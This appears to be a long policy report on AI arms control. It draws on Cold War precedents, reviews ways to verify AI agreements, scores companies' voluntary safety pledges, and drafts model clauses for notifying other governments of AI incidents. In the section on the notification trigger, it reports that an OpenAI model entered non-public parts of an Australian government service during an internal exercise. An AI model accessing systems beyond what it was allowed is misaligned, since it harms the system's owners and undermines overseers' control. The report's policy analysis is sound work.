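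Gorbachev had already tried a unilateral step in 1985, when he halted Soviet nuclear tests and asked the United States to join, but it refused. Bidgood and Revill partly blame the way the offer arrived, in a private letter only a day before the public announcement. But Bush gave Gorbachev even less notice in 1991, briefing and telephoning him on the day of the broadcast. Warmer relations and lower stakes seem more important. In 1985 the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing and suspected that the Soviet offer was aimed at its missile defence research, while in 1991 both sides gave up things they valued less.

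That can change. In February 2026 a US under-secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The 1991 promises removed thousands of weapons but set no limit on how many each side could keep or build later.

### A ban that one side broke from the start

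The Biological Weapons Convention grew out of another unilateral step. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, after scientific advisers had found them slow, unreliable and of little use on a battlefield. Britain proposed a draft treaty with on-site inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union removed the inspection provision when they negotiated the final text, according to Leitenberg (2014) in testimony to a committee of the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. States signed the convention in April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975.

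By then the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme, which grew to 40 to 50 facilities. Some could have produced thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. The United States publicly questioned Soviet compliance in January 1984, but the breakthrough came in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain.

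These dates allow a crude estimate of p. One decisive discovery in about 15 years implies a yearly chance of roughly 0.07. At δ = 0.9, that would deter a state only if its gain from cheating were below 0.6b. If the accusation of January 1984 counts as the discovery instead, it came about nine years after the convention entered into force, so p is about 0.11, which would deter a gain of up to b. The Soviet leaders presumably thought the programme was worth more than that, or didn't expect anybody to find it.

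The aftermath of the discovery was arguably worse for the convention than the delay. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow about the programme on up to 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991, and Gorbachev kept denying that it existed. Soviet documents show that he knew about it, although Leitenberg adds that the military habitually lied to him. Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised access to the military laboratories, but Russian negotiators obstructed the talks until they ended in 1996. The convention stayed in force throughout. The United States and Britain had given up weapons that they considered nearly useless, so they could hardly threaten to build them again. The condition fails for any value of p if discovery carries no penalty.

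Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that outsiders could not know whether the work continued, because three military laboratories remained closed to them. The U.S. Department of State now assesses that Russia maintains an offensive programme. Part of its evidence is classified, so outsiders can't easily judge how much has been learned since.

The table applies the five tests to all four precedents.

| Commitment | Gain from breach | Visible by existing means? | Useful if the other side cheats? | Reversible? | Cheap to begin? | Outcome |
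|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Low | Yes, to the other crew | Partly; fewer collisions | Yes | Yes | Still in force |
| Launch notices, 1988 | Below zero | Yes, by satellite | Yes; fewer misread launches | Yes | Yes | Still in force |
| Nuclear reductions, 1991 | Low at the time | Poorly | Yes; both saved money | Partly | Yes | Deep cuts, never confirmed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | High for the Soviet Union | No | Partly; the US wanted to stop anyway | In law, but hardly in practice | Yes for the US | Secret Soviet breach |

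Commitments seem to hold mainly when breaking them gains little or when breaches are easy to see. The 1991 promises mostly held, even though breaches were hard to see, because there was little to gain from breaking them. Breaches of the convention were also hard to see, but there was more to gain from them. All four commitments were easy for at least one side to begin, so ease helps to get an agreement started but doesn't predict whether it will last.

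Four famous cases can't prove a rule, and the second column benefits from hindsight. In 1972 an American analyst would probably have rated the Soviet gain from a breach as low, because Nixon's advisers saw little use in the weapons. Anyone applying the first test to AI has to estimate what a breach would be worth to the other government, which may value the technology quite differently.

### What outsiders can check about AI

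Under a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could tell two types of Soviet missile apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent, because no test of a model yet gives results that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive. Most verification research is therefore about what surrounds a model, such as buildings, chips, electricity and staff.

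Large data centres are the easiest to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for detecting hidden computing capacity. Six include satellite surveillance, five include power monitoring, and five include whistleblower protection. Most of the proposals are slight variants of one approach, so the overlap is less reassuring than it looks. It also doesn't show whether the measures would still work as dangerous models need less computing power and more groups become able to break the rules.

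*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. A government could also put computers where satellite images show little. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that people have suggested undersea sites as a way to evade an agreement. It adds that it is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale needed to train frontier models, and that nobody had seriously studied how to detect them.

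Chip purchases can be checked against the capacity of known data centres. If a country has bought far more advanced chips than those centres could hold, the rest are somewhere else. Nuclear inspectors similarly track declared material from one plant to the next. The United States already has a reason to follow its chips abroad because it restricts their export. But a chip count would at best show how much computing a country could do, and chips hidden across many small sites would be harder to find than chips in one large building.

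Outsiders can only partly check a company's published safety tests. They can see whether the company released its results before it released the model, and they can rerun some of the tests on the public version. But they can't tell whether the company left out a bad result or is running a stronger, untested model internally. Baker and colleagues therefore separate confirming that a model was produced as claimed from confirming its test results.

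People are the other source of evidence that needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as highly feasible within a year. Whistleblowers would need a reporting channel that their own state can't monitor, and perhaps a guarantee of asylum. Baker and colleagues agree that these methods and national intelligence work are nearly ready, but say their effectiveness is unclear.

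Several weak methods could add up. As an illustration, suppose that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies each have a 10% chance per year of exposing a breach, and interviews 5%. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.23

This is just enough to deter a breach worth 2b. Baker and colleagues describe their verification methods as largely independent, but these three all depend on an insider being willing to talk, so a state that can frighten its scientists weakens all of them together. The Soviet biological programme is a discouraging precedent, because it had dozens of facilities but no decisive defector for more than 14 years. AI researchers may be harder to silence, since many have worked abroad or for rival companies, but a government planning to cheat would presumably choose its staff with that in mind.

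Governments could make outside observation easier by promising not to obstruct it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, borrows a clause from the 1972 treaty on missile defences that bars each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of observation. The draft also provides for declarations, inspections and whistleblower protection, so it evidently does not rely on outside observation alone.

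### Where inspection becomes unavoidable

Outside observation doesn't work for rules about what happens inside a data centre. For example, it can't verify a limit on the size of training runs, because satellite images and power figures don't show what the chips are computing.

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to monitor projects that use thousands of advanced chips over several months. Security features built into the chips could log the chips' activity, vetted devices could intercept the data that passes between chips, or sensors could measure a site's power use to check it against the site's declared work. All three could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress, and the first might require states to replace chips they already own.

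*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes inspectors' visits to data centres and chip factories as possible now, with no technical obstacle. But visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring, so a training run lasting a few months could start and finish between two visits. The most demanding kind of audit, which combines short-notice visits with constant monitoring designed to catch active deception, is not yet feasible.

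A ban on particular kinds of research would be even harder to check, because scientists can test many ideas on far less hardware than a frontier model needs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help, some aimed specifically at covert projects. It ranks them by an informal judgment of costs and benefits, so the list is better read as a research agenda than as a set of working tools.

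The table applies the first two tests to several kinds of AI commitment. The ratings are judgments, and a government with a different view of the technology would rate some commitments differently.

| Commitment | Gain from secret breach | What outsiders can see now | Need for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce very large data centres | Low | Construction and power demand | Little, except for hidden or scattered sites |
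| Warn others of AI incidents that cross borders | Low | The effects abroad | Little |
| Publish safety tests before release | Low to moderate | Whether results appeared; how the public model behaves | Little for publication, more for completeness |
| Report incidents inside a laboratory | Moderate | Only leaks | Whistleblowers at least |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear launch | Low, unless a state fears a surprise attack | Almost nothing | Hard to check at all |
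| Limit the size of training runs | High | The site, but not its purpose | Unavoidable |
| Ban certain research | High | Very little | Unavoidable, with immature methods |

The promise not to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch resembles the reductions of 1991. Nobody can check it properly, but governments have their own reasons to keep it.

The rating for limits on training depends on what governments believe about frontier AI. If they think the winner of a race gets a lasting military and economic lead, the gain from cheating (g) is very large and the lead remains after the cheating is discovered, so even inspection might not be enough. If they think an uncontrolled system would harm its owner as much as anyone else, a secret breach looks more like an unannounced missile launch, and the gain could fall below zero. The United States currently doubts the danger of losing control and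 China does not single it out, so the gain from cheating on a training limit would be large, and the means of discovering it are weak.

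## Whether unverified AI promises have been kept

Since 2023, AI companies have made several sets of voluntary promises to governments, with no inspectors to check them. Outside researchers have scored how well the companies kept these promises. Most of the leading companies published the documents they had promised, but the record is much worse, or impossible to check, for promises about what they would do inside their laboratories. Governments have made fewer promises, so most of the evidence is about companies.

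### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. If they could not, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. They could change their approach later if they made their reasons public.

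Four more companies joined later. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists frameworks from 12 of the 20 in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI have published none. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on its devices.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares what the 12 documents contain. The last row of the table combines three lists from that paper.

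| What companies had done by December 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Agreed to the commitments | 20 |
| Published a safety framework | 12 |
| Included capability thresholds | 9 |
| Also included conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 |

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and offers to help companies write them, so it has an interest in their success. But the documents are public, so anybody can check the counts.

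Some companies were also late. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded in February 2025 that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise, according to the press release *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Meeting every part is a stricter test than having a document. xAI, for example, had a draft at the deadline but no final version until August.

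### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study by the research group SaferAI, rates the 12 documents on 65 weighted criteria. Two researchers scored each document from 0% to 100% on every criterion, and two others reviewed the scores. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

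The criteria come from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation, so low scores partly reflect how new the field is. But a company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion would score a little over 50%. Most companies could therefore promise much more without inventing new provisions. The scoring involves judgment, and SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

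The study covers the documents, not the companies' conduct, but it includes cases where conduct did not match the documents. xAI had promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on the model. A month later, its final framework dropped capability thresholds from the draft that Grok 4 had exceeded in cyber tests. xAI also changed "would" to "may" throughout and no longer promised that outsiders would test its safeguards.

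Google DeepMind's third version replaced a measurable threshold, AI doubling the pace of AI progress, with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also let the company justify releasing a model by how little risk the model added compared with competitors' models.

Neither company clearly justified its changes, although the Seoul text required them to give reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic did explain at length why it removed its promise to pause unilaterally, so it kept the Seoul promise to give reasons. It is harder to say whether it kept the promise not to develop a model whose risks it could not contain.

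The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) says that four leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. For the index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, which may affect the grades, but readers can check the changes to the pledges in the companies' frameworks.

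### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

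The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had had the least time to fulfill its commitments. The table gives the averages for six of the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies make no such models and mostly got the points automatically |
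| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, which also helps to sell them |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government |
| Attacking their own models to find dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk listed |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
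| Protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model | 17% or 23% | The paper gives both figures, because it scores Palantir inconsistently |

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a promise, but the company may still have kept it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company that protected its model weights well but didn't disclose this would score zero for it. Scores can also be too high. Meta received the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

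### Reporting to the OECD

The G7's Hiroshima process, launched in 2023, produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025, the OECD began collecting reports on how organisations apply the code. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that had agreed to take part, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several Japanese firms, and gives a deadline of 15 April. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

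In the reports, companies answer set questions on risk assessment, security, incident reporting and similar subjects, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. Readers can compare companies, but only by what each says about itself. Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed reports. Three of the other six are based in China, which is not in the G7, but Meta, xAI and Mistral are based in member countries.

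The OECD launched a streamlined second version in Paris on 28 May 2026 to attract more organisations, especially small and medium-sized ones (OECD, 2026). G7 ministers welcomed the revision, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. It will probably lead to more reports, but they may add little information about frontier risk, because the most important missing reports are from large developers. A shorter form is unlikely to change Meta's mind, since a company of its size could easily have filled in the long one.

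### What the ministers promised

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers from 27 countries and the EU had set themselves the same deadline at Seoul for their proposals on risk thresholds. They would develop the proposals with companies, academics and civil society.

Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration contains any thresholds, and the companies set the ones in the frameworks themselves. Officials may have exchanged proposals privately, which would have kept the promise because the ministers had not committed to publish or adopt anything. Outsiders therefore can't conclude that the ministers broke it.

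The ministers' record looks poor beside that of the companies, which produced 12 frameworks by their deadline or after it, but the ministers had the harder job. Each company wrote its own framework, whereas 28 parties would have had to agree on the ministers' proposals. No minister was personally responsible for a first draft, and France, which was hosting the next summit, wanted to discuss other topics. States did keep the simplest promise of the series, to meet again in 2024 after Bletchley.

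### The selection problem

Even a good record of compliance may show little. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states keep most of their agreements because most agreements ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. The paper calls an agreement deep if it moves states far from what they would otherwise have done. Deep agreements need stronger enforcement because states gain more by cheating on them.

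Suppose ten companies promise to publish safety tests and eight do so, but seven of those eight would have published them anyway. Compliance is 80%, but the promise has changed the behaviour of only one company. Ten other companies promise to delay each release until outsiders have tested the model, and only four do, none of which would have waited otherwise. Compliance is 40%, but this promise has changed the behaviour of four companies.

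The AI record shows clear signs of selection. METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's framework to September 2023, eight months before Seoul, so Anthropic promised there to publish a framework it already had. The first seven companies to join the White House commitments averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the next eight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

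Even allowing for selection, the Seoul promise probably led at least a few companies to write a framework they would otherwise have written later or not at all. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three policies, so up to nine of the 12 are newer than that. xAI's draft appeared in the month of the deadline, which suggests the deadline had some effect.

Signing seems to have made no difference to companies that then published nothing. Zhipu (now Z.ai), which signed, and Alibaba, which did not, both got a D- for their safety frameworks in the index. Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which did not, both got an F. Four companies are too few to prove anything, but an analyst has no reason to count a signature alone as progress.

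### When a voluntary framework becomes law

Defenders of soft commitments answer that compliance is the wrong way to judge them, because voluntary promises can also help gather information, build habits of cooperation and give legislators a starting point for laws.

They are clearly right about information, since nobody could have compared 12 frameworks or 25 reports that didn't exist. The evidence on habits is weaker. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to give governments access to their models before release, but three had not done so for Britain's AI Safety Institute by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The practice did spread, but slowly and to a different government. Of the US government's five testing agreements with developers, two date from later in 2024 and three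 from May 2026, as Brookings reports.

The defenders' best case is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. According to METR, the law requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies had promised something close to this at Seoul, and the law adds fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI.

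The order of events doesn't prove that Seoul was necessary. California's legislators could have taken the idea from Anthropic's 2023 policy, or from safety rules in other industries. But a dozen companies had already shown they could do what the legislators were requiring, which made it hard for the industry to call the duty impossible.

The law doesn't specify the thresholds. A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* treats the older voluntary policy as the more comprehensive of the two. The Future of Life Institute found that several companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that some of these still lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits.

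Companies don't necessarily write their legal duties into their policies either. OpenAI told the institute in 2026 that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although SB 53 already obliged developers to report some of them.

### Which promises companies kept

The table compares seven promises by whether they named who had to act, set a date and called for something the public could see.

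| Promise | Named actor? | Date? | Public product? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Yes | February 2025 | Yes | 12 of 20, some late |
| Companies stop if they can't contain a risk (Seoul) | Yes | None | No | Four leading companies weakened their pause pledges |
| Companies describe what their models can do (White House) | Yes | None | Yes | 16 of 16 |
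| Companies share risk information with the government (White House) | Yes | None | No | Evidence for 2 of 16 |
| Companies report to the OECD (Hiroshima) | Yes | April 2025 | Yes | 25 reports, but only 3 of 9 major developers |
| Developers give access before release (Bletchley) | Yes | None | No | 1 of 4 after about six months |
| Ministers develop proposals on thresholds (Seoul) | No | February 2025 | No | Nothing in later summit texts |

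Compliance was most consistent for promises that called for a public product. This is partly because researchers can only count what they can see. In March 2025, a group of leading developers announced an agreement to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. A year later, the group said that members had done so, but didn't specify who had shared what. If that is true, they kept a promise that would still score badly in any study of public documents.

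Public products also tend to take little effort. Publishing a framework takes some staff time, while a company that halts development could lose its place in the market. The promises to publish may have been kept more often because they were easier to keep. If so, adding a public product to a harder promise would make a breach more visible but would not make compliance much more likely.

A deadline seems to help when the promise names who must meet it. The companies and the ministers at Seoul had the same deadline, but only the companies' promise specified who had to do what. It is harder to judge how much naming an actor matters, because every company promise in the table named one.

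### From companies to governments

The compliance rates shouldn't be applied to states. Companies answer to governments, and those that signed in 2023 and 2024 knew regulation might follow. Under the White House text, the commitments would last until regulations on the same issues came into force. No legislature can turn a promise by the United States or China into law over that government's objections, so the move from the Seoul commitments to SB 53 has no real international equivalent. Governments can also classify documents and prosecute officials who leak them, which makes their private conduct harder to check than a company's.

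States can at least retaliate in kind when a promise is broken. If the United States stopped warning Russia about missile launches, Russia could stop too, and both would be less safe. A company that breaks a promise to the public instead faces bad publicity and may lose some customers.

The findings about visible products and named actors should apply to governments as well as companies, because they concern what outsiders can see. A government that misses a promised publication date will find that as hard to hide as a company would.

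The company record is probably most useful as a guide to restraint that requires sacrifice. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they could support a pause in frontier development, but only if rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None would commit to stopping first. Governments raise the same objection to limits on military AI when a rival has not joined, and these companies raised it despite having publicly warned of the danger. A government that doubts the danger, or that sees AI as a source of military power, has even less reason to promise to stop alone.

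## How to draft a commitment and test it against recorded objections

Warning other governments about AI incidents that cross borders is one of the few commitments that could work with little inspection, and the United States and China have already agreed to a channel for it. Most of the details are still missing, including what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

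A drafter who wanted to fill these gaps would have eight decisions to make, roughly in this order.

| Decision | Choice for incident notice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one act | Send a notice | A second promise, such as joint investigations, gives a government that dislikes investigations a reason to refuse both |
| Name the actor | Each national government, through one named office | The ministers at Seoul made nobody responsible for their threshold proposals, and later summit texts contain none |
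| Define the trigger | An effect in another participating country | The other country has some chance of seeing it |
| Set the deadline | 72 hours, or 24 if the effects continue | American companies will already face a 72-hour duty in New York |
| Choose forum and legal form | A political commitment among those who join, with no new body | Washington rejects global bodies, and several states resist binding texts |
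| Allow a statement of interpretation | Yes, but not one that cancels the duty | Türkiye joined the consensus on the autonomous weapons report after stating its own reading |
| Provide for review | A meeting every year | The yearly review has helped the Incidents at Sea agreement through several crises |
| Say what happens if a party stays silent | The affected government may ask, and may publish that it got no answer | India took two days to acknowledge its stray missile in 2022 |

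### The trigger

An OpenAI accident shows how much a notification commitment depends on which events trigger it. In June 2026, one of the company's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. A commitment to give notice only of damage would not have required the US government to notify Australia, but one that also covered unauthorised entry into a government system would have required notice as soon as the US government learned of the entry.

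The broader trigger is better, because nobody knows in the first hours whether an intruder has done any damage. But Hugging Face is a private company based in the United States, so this trigger would miss the July break-in there unless the attack also reached a public service in another participating country. If a drafter extended the trigger to every private computer system abroad, governments would have to report ordinary online fraud whenever the criminals used AI, and the few important notices would be hard to find among the rest.

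The drafter could instead cover any loss of control inside a laboratory, even one with no effects abroad. This would catch the most worrying incidents early, but usually only a leak could expose a breach. A drafter who wants to avoid inspection should therefore leave this broader coverage for a later agreement.

Even when an AI incident has effects abroad, they are less visible than a collision at sea. Administrators who find an intruder in a database may not know that it was an AI system, or whose system it was. The chance of discovery is therefore lower than it was for the Cold War navies, though there is also fairly little to gain from hiding the incident.

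### The deadline

Drafters can use two American state laws as reference points for reporting deadlines. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under both laws, companies report to authorities in their own country. A promise between governments adds a second step, in which one government tells the others about the incident.

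The delay depends on when the national government's clock starts. If a company takes the full 15 days that California allows and the national government then takes its full 72 hours, the affected country may hear nothing for 18 days, even if California's officials forward the report immediately. With a New York report, the total is six days. If the national clock started only when a federal office received the report, slow forwarding could add weeks. The clock should therefore start when any public authority in the country learns of the incident. The US government might object that it can't answer for a state agency, and a drafter could then allow one extra day for forwarding.

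A 72-hour deadline adds little to what New York already requires of the companies, so critics could say that it suffers from the selection problem, in which parties promise what they would have done anyway. They would be partly right, but under this commitment a foreign government also receives the warning, which neither state law requires.

Shorter deadlines produce more mistakes. An engineer who has looked at the logs for only six hours may blame the wrong model, and a false alarm between rivals can do serious damage. The text should let the sender correct or withdraw a notice without penalty.

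### What governments might fear to disclose

The United States might worry that a notice would reveal to China how capable an unreleased model is, which company had the accident, or how American agencies detected it. China has objected to missile launch notices because they could help foreign intelligence, and could object to AI notices for the same reason. It might also suspect that the United States would use China's notices to justify tighter controls on chips. Russia would presumably worry about exposing hackers who work for the state. The EU has to protect personal data, trade secrets and criminal investigations. Members of the Group of 77 would probably receive notices more often than they sent them, but a poor country may not want to announce that its hospital network is easy to break into. Most of these concerns are guesses, since no government has published its objections to a clause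 of this kind.

Limiting the information shared can address several of the fears at once. The recipient needs to know what the system is doing to its computers and how to stop it. That rarely requires naming the company and almost never requires sharing the model itself. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, similarly suggested that the two governments might start with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details.

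A government that is allowed to withhold information can withhold too much. The rule used for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) would help. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it did so to avoid speeding up other developers. Readers knew that they were getting the main conclusions with much less supporting evidence than METR had.

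A notice could contain a similar statement about omissions, but it would be weaker than METR's, because METR had seen the redacted evidence and a foreign government would have to rely on the sender's word.

### Model clauses

These clauses are illustrative and do not come from any government's proposal.

1. **Duty.** Each participating government will notify an affected participating government of a serious AI incident, through the office it has named for this purpose.
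2. **Trigger.** A serious AI incident occurs when an AI system that somebody developed or operates in one participating country enters a government or essential-service computer system in another without permission, disrupts such a system, or contributes to death or serious injury there. These clauses do not cover operations that a government has ordered.
3. **Deadline.** The government will send the notice within 72 hours after any of its public authorities has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, or within 24 hours if the effects continue. It may correct or withdraw the notice later.
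4. **Contents.** The notice will state which systems the incident affects, when the effects began, whether they continue and how the recipient can limit them. The sender may omit the developer's name, source code, training data, the model itself and the means of detection. It will state whether any omission affects its advice.
5. **Liability.** A notice is not an admission of fault.
6. **Interpretation.** On joining, a government may publish a statement of how it reads these clauses. The statement may not remove the duty or lengthen the deadline.
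7. **Silence.** An affected government may ask another about a suspected incident. If it receives no answer within 48 hours, it may inform the other participants and publish the fact that it asked.
8. **Review.** Participants will meet every year and publish the number of notices and unanswered questions.
9. **Other rules.** These clauses do not limit stricter duties under national law or a later treaty.

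The largest gap in the draft is clause 2's exemption for operations that a government has ordered. The draft includes it because no government will report its own hacking, and none would sign a text that required it. The exemption also gives governments a reason to report their companies' accidents quickly. If Australia finds an American AI system in its network and receives no notice, it may suspect that Washington sent the system. But a government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident, and the clauses include no way to check.

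Clause 7 lets the affected government act instead of just waiting. The only penalty is publicity, but the question also creates a dated record, which makes it harder for the other government to claim later that it did not know.

### Four candidates against the record

The table shows how each government or group would probably respond to four possible commitments. These predictions are based on the refusals and acceptances set out earlier, with a few additions from November and December. Any answer for Russia on AI incidents and testing would be a guess, so the table marks those entries as unknown.

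| Candidate | United States | China | Russia | EU | Group of 77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Yes between governments; no to a global office | Probably yes, with narrow contents | Unknown, though it sends missile launch notices | Probably yes | Probably yes, if members receive notices and help |
| Human decision over nuclear use | Possible in a leaders' text; it voted no in the General Assembly | Probably yes, as in 2024 | Doubtful; it voted no | No common position; France voted no on the 2025 text | Probably yes for many members |
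| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Probably yes; it expects to do this with China | Possible, but not on its public list | Unknown | Probably yes | Yes, if training comes with it |
| Cap on model capability | No | Probably no | Probably no | Unknown | Unknown; some may fear lasting dependence |

Incident notice does best because the objections to it are mostly about the forum, which a drafter can change. The cap does worst because the objections concern its substance, who would decide, and how anyone would check compliance.

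#### Human decision over nuclear use

A one-sentence promise would be enough: "A human being will make every decision to use a nuclear weapon." The verb "make" matters because, in Bessent's account of the Shenzhen conversation, humans were only "involved" in military decisions.

The United States, Britain and France voted against the 2025 resolution even though they had already promised human control in their joint paper, so they probably objected to the rest of the resolution or to the idea of the Assembly supervising their nuclear forces. A text among nuclear powers would avoid both problems.

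In Shenzhen, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, where such a commitment could be proposed. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) point out in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the leaders gave no time frame. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the other two countries. That objection shouldn't apply to a promise about who makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, because such a promise wouldn't involve counting or limiting warheads.

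Russia is the harder case, because its vote against the 2025 resolution has no companion statement like the Western joint paper or the Lima text. The easiest test is to propose the sentence for the next three-way declaration. We would learn a good deal from a refusal and much less from an acceptance, because Moscow would give up almost nothing by making the promise. A second version of the same story, Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), reports Putin's remark that the Shenzhen declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

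#### Methods for testing models before release

Washington expected to discuss testing with Beijing, but EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list it. ChinaTechNews reported that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That objection should not rule out an exchange of testing methods, which doesn't require any company to change what it does.

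A narrow version might commit each government to giving the other a yearly description of how its experts test models for one named danger, such as the ability to break into power grids. The commitment should exclude test results, which would reveal how strong the models are. It should also exclude the test questions, because a developer who had them could train a model to pass, and questions about biological weapons may be hazardous in themselves.

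Each side can see whether the other's document arrived on time, so the promise needs no inspectors. The more likely failure is that a document arrives on time but contains nothing new. Reviewers could check for this by asking whether the recipient's testers changed anything after reading it. Two or three years of documents with little new in them would show that the exchange had become a formality.

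### A cap on capability

The fourth candidate comes from the companies rather than governments. In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve, and developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

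The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a text of *N* tokens, let *pᵢ* be the probability the model gave to the token that actually came in position *i*. Then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-fifth has a perplexity of 5, as if it were always choosing among five equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so capping capability means setting a minimum perplexity.

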